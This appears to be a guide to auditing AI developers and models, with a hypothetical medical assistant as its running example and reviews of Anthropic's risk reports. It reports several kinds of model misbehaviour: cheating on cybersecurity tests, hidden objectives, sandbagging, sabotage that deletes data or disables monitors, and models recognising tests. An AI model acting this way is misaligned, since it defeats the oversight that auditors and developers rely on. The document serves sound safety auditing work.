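A complete log is useful only if someone reads it. In September, Anthropic published an account of four cybersecurity tests in which its models reached the open internet because of a configuration error. It found them by scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and one incident from January remained undiscovered until August. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An auditor should therefore ask who reads the logs, how often, and what they look for.

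An auditor can use repetition to test safeguards as well as results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, recommends attacking Anthropic's own review processes, such as the monitoring of its coding agents. DoseHelper's auditor could submit a harmless dummy version with no test records to see whether the release system blocks it. This would only test whether the block works now, so the auditor could also check the logs to see whether anyone had switched it off earlier in the year.

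### Why a second kind of evidence helps more

An auditor who doubts one approval form may be tempted to ask for more forms. But if staff routinely fill them in after the release, every form will have the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from reliability engineering for reviewers with a shared weakness, and it can be adapted to evidence. Let *g* be the chance that a shared fault makes every check of one kind miss a breach, and *q* the chance that a single check misses it for some other reason. Then for *k* checks of that kind:

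> P(all miss) = g + (1 − g)qᵏ

Suppose *g* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1. One check misses the breach 28% of the time, and three checks miss it 20.1% of the time. Adding more checks of the same kind can't bring this below 20%. But if the auditor pairs one check with another of a different kind, which misses just as often but has unrelated faults, the chance that both miss is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8%.

The two kinds have to be truly independent. If software fills in the approval form from the test log, an error in the log will appear in both. An employee who has just read the company's written answer may repeat it, and the interview then adds very little to the document.

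### Sampling the release decisions

A developer may make thousands of release decisions a year if it counts every change to the model, its instructions, its filters and its drug database. Suppose DoseHelper's developer made 5,000 and broke its own rule in 2% of them. The chance that *n* randomly chosen records include at least one breach is very close to

> 1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 60 records, the auditor has about a 70% chance of finding the problem. For a 95% chance, it needs about 149 records. Both figures assume that the auditor recognizes every breach it reads. If it recognizes only 80% of them, 60 records give a 62% chance, and it needs 186 to reach 95%.

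These numbers change when there are few decisions. If a developer made only 50 decisions and broke the rule in one, an auditor would have to read 48 of them for a 95% chance of including the breach, so the auditor might as well read all 50.

A clean sample can also show only that breaches are probably rarer than 2%. The developer claimed that every version passed except two, so a third exception would disprove the claim. The auditor should therefore have software compare all 5,000 releases with the test log and use the random sample to check by hand whether the log entries are genuine.

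If the developer chooses the records, these calculations no longer apply. If there were 100 breaches among 5,000 decisions, the developer could hand over up to 4,900 clean records. The auditor would see the same clean sample whether the breach rate was 2% or zero, so the sample would provide no evidence about the rate. Records chosen by the developer can still help an auditor learn how the process is supposed to work, and any breach among them counts against the claim.

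Even when the auditor picks the records, a developer can influence the sample by leaving emergency releases off the list they are drawn from. To catch such omissions, the auditor can use server records or answers saved over the year to identify versions that customers received, then look for the test record of each. The developer should also publish a hash of the full list before the draw, and the auditor should pick the records with a random number that neither side controls. A short deadline for handing over the records gives the developer less time to alter them.

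### Logs that reveal tampering

Someone could still edit the records before the auditor arrives. A *tamper-evident log* makes such edits detectable. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry as it arrives. It then hashes the codes in pairs, repeating this until only one code is left. The developer sends this final code to an outside witness every day. If anyone later changes or deletes an entry, the log will no longer produce the code that the witness holds. To prove that an entry was in a log of a million entries, the developer reveals it with about 20 of the intermediate codes, and the auditor recalculates the final code and compares it with the witness's copy.

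Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. An AI agent's own account of what it did scores 0, and ordinary logs that the provider controls score 1. A log with an outside witness scores 2 rather than 3, because the developer could have written a false entry in the first place. Records produced inside protected hardware can score 3.

Even a log that scores 2 makes cheating harder, because a developer that skips a test in January has to invent the result that month, before it knows which records the auditor will pick or what other evidence will turn up.

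An unaltered log may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because it might have captured only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases the recording had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A truncated page still has a valid hash, which an outside witness would have confirmed. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to come with a statement of whether the recording finished, what population it covers, and what it leaves out and why.

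This statement depends on the developer knowing what is missing, and Anthropic did not know in the case of its contractors. They exchanged about 133 million messages with Anthropic's models on platforms where the filters recorded nothing. A comparison with an outside count is more likely to reveal such a gap. An auditor who compared the number of requests the servers handled with the number the filters checked would have noticed the difference.

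### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

METR's review of Anthropic's Summer 2025 sabotage risk report relied mostly on documents. On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft that included the text it planned to redact. It also shared a critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also had its own measurements of the model's abilities and permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

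METR then asked Anthropic to complete the assurance checklist. After reading the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately for one-on-one interviews. By the time it published the review in October, METR had managed to interview one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

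One interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the knowledgeable staff knew an answer was false and would say so, interviewing one knowledgeable employee at random would have a 20% chance of revealing it, and METR would have needed 14 such interviews for a 95% chance. Volunteers are also not a random sample, although METR's freedom to approach other people reduced that problem.

METR had also asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available inside the company so that employees could review the answers. This is a good way to find errors, but employees who have read the answers can no longer give an independent account in interviews. An auditor can avoid this by holding the interviews first and circulating the answers afterwards.

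METR asked for more detail on five subjects. One of these requests was the most useful check, because it led Anthropic to correct its first answer about training pressure on the chain of thought. The mistake appears to have come from miscommunication inside the company. An auditor can catch such mistakes by asking how the developer knows each answer is true. But Anthropic found this one itself, and a developer that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer with some plausible detail.

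In response to METR's other follow-up questions, Anthropic supplied evidence about the accuracy of its monitors and about a deceptive persona seen in early versions of the model. Anthropic also explained how it had estimated the increase in computing power between models, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. METR considered testing the monitors on its own examples of bad behavior by AI agents, then decided with Anthropic's researchers that the examples did not closely match what the monitors were designed to detect.

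METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. This answer was slightly narrower than the question, and it could not reveal concerns that employees had not raised.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic had revised its report in response to some of METR's objections and answered others in conversation or in writing. The drop is evidence that the review improved the report, but a reviewer who had become more lenient could also have listed fewer issues. METR published only the last version, so readers could not compare the two. METR says that Anthropic's check for confidential material before publication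 led to no changes.

The review also had no power to delay the report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* states that the team largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and that it chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

### A missing answer counted as a no

METR's May 2026 review examined the claim in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had become too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

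Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. But its system card for the model showed that five had initially given other answers. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic messaged those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says METR then learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer.

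The survey had more serious faults than the miscount. Its lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Anthropic also followed up only on the alarming answers, so the follow-ups could reduce the number of alarming answers but not increase it. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard to change their answer, but it had received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

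METR had missed the miscount two months earlier. Its March review of the separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 criticized the same survey and said all five employees had changed their answers after the follow-up. METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for that review. An auditor with the original messages could have counted the replies in a few minutes, so auditors should ask for raw answers before discussing how to interpret them.

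METR agreed in May that the risk was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. The quality of a company's evidence will matter more for models it uses only internally, because there won't be months of public use to provide reassurance.

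This time METR published two versions of its review and explained the differences. The updated version drops the miscount and one minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct them. METR recommends that readers use the original. Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's reviews of its February reports but did not use it. It had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so if it had vetoed one, readers would at least have had reason to ask why that review never appeared.

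### What a review of the developer's argument can miss

A reviewer can find many faults by reading a developer's argument closely and comparing it with other documents. The five employees' first answers were in a published system card. The gap in Anthropic's reasoning could also be found by reading the text. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically, and create much the same dangers, without automating all of it. Private correspondence can add facts that the report leaves out. For the March review, Anthropic told METR that an automated scan for tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the training tasks, and that one set of experiments had methodological problems. METR took the second disclosure as a slight reason to expect undiscovered flaws in other experiments.

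If two reviewers work separately, comparing their lists of flaws gives an estimate of how many they both missed. If one lists 12 and the other lists 10, with six on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are left. The estimate is too low if some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR both reviewed the 2025 report, but METR saw the team's draft near the start of its own review, so comparing their lists would not give a reliable estimate. A developer could easily keep the two reviews separate until both were complete.

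Neither reviewer is likely to find a fact missing from all the material they receive. The February risk report was wrong about chemical and biological weapons because its writers did not know that filters were missing on contractors' chats. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". METR had not reviewed those sections, but a reviewer who did would have read a coherent argument about the safeguards that did not mention the contractors. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to look beyond the argument, for example by asking for a list of everyone who could use the models and checking which safeguards applied to each group.

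Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on good faith and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the process.

An auditor can instead build its own account of the risk, as METR did in its pilot with four companies in early 2026. This lets the auditor decide which questions matter, but it still needs the companies to answer them. METR did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and a company could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

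Auditors can also check whether a developer followed its own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments. Such a reviewer can sample decisions and look for breaches without accepting the company's argument about risk. But the review covers only compliance, so a company that followed an inadequate procedure could still pass.

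### Letting staff report false statements

Employees may know things that are in neither the report nor the logs. They can correct a false statement only if they see it, so the auditor should check which employees can read what the developer told the auditor. Anthropic (2025) made the redacted text of the 2025 report available to its technical employees as well as to METR. Under its current policy, the company promises to share the full text of each risk report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

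The same policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients. If the report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person who made the report from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

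These are sensible rules, but the reports go to people inside the company, and the policy says only that Anthropic *may* tell the public about a serious breach. The auditor should see the number of reports, their subjects and what the company did about each. If there are no reports, the auditor should ask staff in private whether they know how to make one and would feel safe doing so. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some employees at other companies may doubt that reporting is safe.

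Staff and contractors should also be able to contact the auditor directly, without telling their employer. Anthropic's policy describes a reporting process for its own staff, but about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access through the platforms without filters. In April 2026, a tip from outside the company revealed that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web, this route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

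## Checking what the system is meant to do and what it tends to do

DoseHelper's developer could keep perfect records, pass every test of dose accuracy, and still sell an assistant that steers nurses toward a sponsor's drugs. The auditor has to check what the developer intends and what the model tends to do separately, and the evidence about the model's tendencies is much weaker.

### Comparing the public specification with the private documents

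Some developers publish a *behavior specification*, a document that describes how their models should act. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Suppose DoseHelper's specification promises that the assistant recommends medicines on clinical grounds alone. The auditor can look for contradictions in several places:

| Where to look | What would contradict the promise |
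|---|---|
| Hidden instructions and filters | An instruction to name the sponsor's drug first when two drugs are equally good |
| Training objectives | A grading rule that gives extra points for mentioning the sponsor's brand |
| Planned uses | A contract that promises the sponsor a prominent place in answers |
| Conduct | Complaints about biased answers that staff closed without investigating |

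The auditor should compare the public specification with the system's instructions, rewards and tests in both directions. First, it looks for the instruction, reward or test that puts each public promise into effect, since a promise without one may be only marketing. Then it checks whether a reader of the specification would have expected each private instruction and reward. Only this second check can reveal a practice that the specification never mentions.

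A contradiction between documents is evidence about the developer's honesty, but biased answers alone may not be. Suppose the graders reward answers that name a brand, and the sponsor's drug happens to be the only one with a brand name in the training examples. The model would learn to favor that drug even though nobody at the company wanted it to. In that case, the auditor should report a faulty training objective rather than accuse the developer of dishonesty.

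The documents may also show no problem because nobody wrote down the real motive, so the auditor needs to test the assistant's answers too. Pharmacists could write 1,000 questions for which two drugs are equally suitable. For each question, the auditor picks one of the two at random and labels it as the sponsor's in a test copy of the drug database. An assistant that ignores the label should choose the labeled drug about 500 times. It would choose it 540 or more times only about 0.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a count that high. A test of dose accuracy would miss this bias, because the assistant can give the correct dose for whichever drug it chooses.

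This experiment detects a preference that depends on the label. If training has attached the preference to the drug's name, moving the label won't reveal it, so the auditor should also compare the assistant's choices with those of pharmacists who don't know who the sponsor is.

### How closely models follow published specifications

Developers' specifications are a good source of claims to test. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from eleven documents and asked a panel of AI models which ones an assistant could break in a single response. The panel judged that an assistant could break 68% of the rules in the OpenAI and Anthropic specifications this way, but only 25% of those in financial conduct regulations, which mostly tell firms what to do.

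Rhodes and Singer then wrote four prompts for each testable rule, ranging from a direct request to an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. When the model developer's own document treated a rule as a hard constraint, Claude Haiku broke it in 0 of 88 trials, Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 58 of 160 (36%).

The version of GPT-4o tested came out sixteen months before the specification it was judged against. On a matched set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 31.7% of cases, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. But two models from outside OpenAI broke the same OpenAI rules only 22% and 23% of the time. Haiku had no violations, but its result covers only 22 rules, too few to support a claim of near-perfect compliance.

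A developer can also raise its model's compliance rate by writing a document that is easier to follow. Every model scored higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's specification, including three models from companies that wrote neither. Once Rhodes and Singer accounted for this difference, they found no clear sign that models follow their own developer's document better than a competitor's. An auditor who reports a compliance rate should therefore also report how an unrelated model scores on the same rules.

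The measured violation rate also depends on the judge. Rhodes and Singer used an AI model to decide whether each response broke the rule, then had two other models judge a sample again. GPT-4o's rate of hard violations was 35% with the first judge, 22.5% with the second and 42.5% with the third. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. An auditor can use these results to say that one model follows its rules better than another, but shouldn't publish a single rate without naming the judge and giving the range across judges.

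The rates may also be somewhat too high. The extraction sometimes dropped a rule's qualifications, which makes the rule easier to break. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant requesting prohibited content, and leading models usually obey such rules.

An earlier study, *SpecEval* (2025), gave each judge the relevant statement from a specification with examples of good and bad responses. In its main test, each model judged its own responses against its developer's specification. Even then, developers differed by nearly 20% in how consistently their models complied, and averaging the verdicts of judges from three companies gave similar results. Both studies tested models rather than finished products, so DoseHelper's auditor would still have to run its own test with the product's hidden instructions and drug database in place.

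### What it means for a model to have a goal

In an audit, a *goal* is a pattern of behavior that holds across situations. If DoseHelper names the sponsor's painkiller once, that may be chance. Suppose it also does so when a nurse asks for the cheapest option, when it summarizes a study that favored a competitor, and after the developer has deleted every instruction about sponsors. The auditor can then reasonably say that the system has a goal of promoting the drug. This is a prediction about what the model will do in untested situations, and it doesn't imply that the model has desires or experiences.

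The pattern may appear only in particular circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment from "context-dependent" misalignment, which an auditor can miss by testing the wrong context. For example, one model built for research gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so even a thousand conversations with ordinary customers would not reveal the behavior.

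A model's own answer about what it is trying to do is weak evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model it had examined for cheating sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, for instance by attacking a system outside the permitted area. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not reliably acknowledge this when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. The models also often did not mention the cheating in their chains of thought, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

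Models can also report faults they don't have. In one experiment, researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and it often reported misbehavior that nobody had trained into it. An auditor should treat such a report as a lead and look for the behavior itself.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

If auditors can't rely on a model's descriptions of itself, they need to know how often their other methods work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving auditors a model with a hidden objective that the researchers already knew.

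They first trained the model on fake documents describing invented biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned an objective of exploiting these biases to earn higher scores, and further training taught it to conceal that objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only query the model. It could not search the training data for the documents that had taught the model its objective, or examine the model's activations for traces of it, so it had to guess which questions would expose a behavior the model had been trained to hide.

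The paper also introduced a technique that requires much less access than having the model's weights. A chat model normally writes the assistant's replies, and the concealment training applied to those replies. An auditor can instead have the model write the *user's* next message, which sometimes reveals what the assistant's replies leave out. This requires control over the input format, which many commercial services don't allow.

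The experiment supports giving auditors training data and weights when a developer claims that its model has no hidden objective. But it involved one model and four teams with different access, so an auditor could not quote "three out of four" as a detection rate for other models. The only model tested did have a hidden objective, so teams faced no penalty for being too suspicious.

### When auditors accuse innocent models

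Auditors did badly in a later exercise that included innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

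The auditing team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

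Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Some models that had not been holding back also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do should therefore train it briefly on the test task and retest it, without trying to settle whether it was sandbagging.

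Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that learned to underperform by itself could be easier to catch, because it might write out its reasoning about doing so, or harder to catch if it adapted to the auditor's methods.

### Automated auditing agents

Human teams are expensive, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like, so they can measure how often it succeeds. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built three such agents at Anthropic and described them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

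The first agent investigated the same model as the four human teams, with tools for chatting, searching the training data and examining the model's internals. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to stick to an early theory, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the internals were both essential to success, which fits the human teams' results. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

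Another agent wrote tests for a behavior a researcher had named, and 88% of the time its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The last agent held hundreds of conversations, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test problems for such agents. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

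With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% when they had used documents describing the behavior and the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions, but 22.2% when they had used example conversations and the stronger method. No tool helped much in the second case.

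Tools for examining the models' internals did worse than the best chat-based ones in this benchmark. This doesn't necessarily count against deeper access, because the agent had no tool for searching the training data and often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the hidden behavior was faking solutions to programming tests, and the internal features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same access.

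Because the agent gets ten guesses, these rates overstate how well it would do as an auditor. An auditor who made ten accusations, nine of them false, would not have succeeded in any useful sense. All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would make accusations about a model with nothing to find.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real audit by testing a light version of the process that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. Three of the five models they tested had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit. A researcher who normally does this job had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly.

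The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehavior, hid that evidence. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor should do the same, because one transcript in which a model disables a safety monitor matters more than a reassuring average.

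These saboteurs had not learned to hide what they did, so this was the easiest version of the problem. Also, with three catches in three attempts, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

### What planted faults can tell an auditor

METR objected to this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. Anthropic had cited work by Marks and by Bricken as a reason to trust its alignment audits. METR was not surprised that auditors could find behaviors so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially when they could search the training data. It thought these experiments gave little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch much subtler or rarer problems.

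Planting faults in a model lets evaluators calculate what share of them an auditor finds. If an auditor finds three problems in a real model, nobody can calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many problems the model had. Bricken and colleagues make this argument for planting faults, though they concede that artificial behaviors may not resemble real ones.

METR's objection seems right about the experiments it discussed, and later work has partly answered it by making the faults harder to find. The drop from 51.3% to 22.2% in AuditBench shows how misleading a rate from easy cases would be. But even the harder models may be too easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training could be more diffuse. The auditor can reduce this problem by planting the kind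 of fault it is worried about. For DoseHelper, that means planting a preference for a sponsor that appears in one conversation in a thousand, or only with one group of patients.

Real incidents also provide a known answer to check a search against, though only after something has gone wrong. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Software then scanned the much larger collection described earlier, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. This wider search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

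The second search found all four incidents, which gives some reason to trust it. At 95% confidence, it would catch at least 47% of similar incidents. But all four came from tests by the same outside partner with the same configuration error, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated incidents would be. Other auditors could likewise check whether their methods would have found past incidents before anyone reported them. METR's list of updates includes a July 2026 note on the questions such investigations should answer and the access they might need.

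### Models that recognize tests

All these detection rates depend on a model behaving during an audit roughly as it does elsewhere, an assumption that is getting harder to defend. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of six models. In one test, the models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures count only suspicions that a model wrote down. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

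Auditors have relied on the chain of thought to detect this, but it is becoming less reliable too. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The abstract of the underlying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

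Written reasoning can even mislead the reader. Exame describes a UK AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. The checking model missed 19% of the violating records when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. The number of records is not public, and nobody has explained the result. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped. An auditor should therefore judge the actions before reading the model's explanation of them, and then check whether the explanation gives a good reason to change the verdict.

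### What an auditor can justify saying

An auditor that finds a harmful tendency can report it directly, such as "DoseHelper chose the sponsor's drug in 540 of 1,000 balanced cases." If it finds none, it can report that its methods found no evidence of harmful goals and how often those methods detect faults known to be present, but it can't say that the system has no such goals.

The sentence should include the rate because the rate affects how much a clean result should reassure the hospital. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that DoseHelper has a hidden preference for the sponsor, and that the auditor's search never reports a preference that isn't there. If the search finds 58% of such preferences, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, as on the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance falls to about 8%. If DoseHelper recognizes the audit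 and behaves well, the search finds nothing whether or not the preference exists, so the hospital's estimate should stay at 10%.

Graded words such as "unlikely" need similar care. Anthropic's August report concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in its models. The report gives four arguments for this, but rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Several moderate arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If models recognize when they are being tested, that could undermine both the assessment of the current models and the company's reassuring experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, and an auditor should say how much the conclusion depends on models not recognizing tests.

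The auditor also has to state what it examined. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say before giving any conclusion that METR's review was relatively lightweight, that it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

For DoseHelper, a justified finding might read as follows, with invented figures:

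> The auditor found no evidence that DoseHelper 3.2 favors the sponsor's drugs. It compared the published specification with the hidden instructions, training rewards and sponsorship contracts, and looked for biased answers by querying the system and reading its raw chain of thought. Using the same search, the auditor found 29 of 50 preferences that a second team had planted in test copies, including 4 of the 18 that the team had trained the model to conceal. It also wrongly reported a preference in 2 of 20 copies that had none planted. The auditor did not search for preferences that appear only in languages other than English, and it cannot rule out that the system recognized the tests.

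## Reporting the result without revealing the secrets

The hospital will see a public report on the audit of DoseHelper, but never the transcripts, logs and contracts behind the audit. The developer may also have removed parts of the report. The auditor therefore has to describe the audit well enough for the hospital to judge how far it can rely on the conclusion.

### What the report should include

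The entries below are invented, but an auditor of any AI system could fill in the same eleven items.

| Item | Entry for DoseHelper |
|---|---|
| Scope | The rate of wrong adult doses, and the release tests since January 1; not security or use with children |
| System version | DoseHelper 3.2 as configured on November 1, 2026, with its published hash |
| Access given and refused | Queries, test logs, release records and private interviews; the developer refused access to the training data |
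| Methods | 3,000 secret questions with a pass mark fixed in advance; a comparison of every release with the test log |
| Assurance level | Limited: the auditor took the developer's word that its list of releases was complete |
| Conclusion | The evidence supports the claimed failure rate; the claim about release tests is false, because a third version skipped them |
| Disagreements | One of four auditors thought the questions too easy; the developer disputes the third exception |
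| Redactions | A prompt that defeats the filters, and two employees' names; neither affects the conclusion |
| Who paid | A pooled fund, at a flat fee |
| Who could veto | Nobody; the developer had ten days to request redactions |
| What ends the conclusion | Any change to the model, instructions, filters or drug database; a serious incident; otherwise May 1, 2027 |

Because the auditor was refused access to the training data, it could not search the data for questions like those in the test. The hospital should therefore put somewhat less weight on the good score.

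An auditor can identify a model version without revealing what it is. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR referred to three unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic supplied these codenames for METR's use, and that METR understood the company used others internally. Readers could still learn that the models finished training between July and October.

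The entry on payment should cover other ties as well. METR's policy is to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it could not remove. One member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who did not have that conflict.

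### Four tests for a redaction

In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR judged the company's redactions on scope, justification, balance of interests and materiality. DoseHelper's auditor could apply the same four tests to a paragraph about a prompt that defeats the product's filters.

To check the scope, the auditor asks whether the developer wants to remove more than its reason covers. The developer can black out the prompt, but not the number of times it worked. To check the justification, the auditor decides whether the reason is good. The developer can withhold the prompt because publishing it could help attackers, but not because it would be embarrassing, and no reason is good if the prompt is already on the internet.

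The auditor weighs the harm from publishing a passage against what readers lose without it. Often a substitute, such as a range in place of an exact figure, can limit the harm and still inform readers. A passage is material if seeing it might change a reader's conclusion or their confidence in it.

A redaction can pass the first three tests and still be material. The auditor can then accept it, but should note beside the gap that the conclusion depends on what was removed.

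A developer can avoid all four tests by leaving material out of its report instead of redacting it. When METR reviewed the February 2026 section on automated research, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a survey, and only summarized them. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. An auditor should apply the four tests to omissions too, starting with the developer's list of everything it is withholding.

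### METR's rules of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, METR published its approach to risk assessment. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Under this approach, METR keeps the right to disclose whether the developer redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

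These two facts take only a few lines to state, and they can vary widely between reports. For METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Sato listed three redactions: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of them affected the conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. But in November, METR had to report that most of its best evidence was missing.

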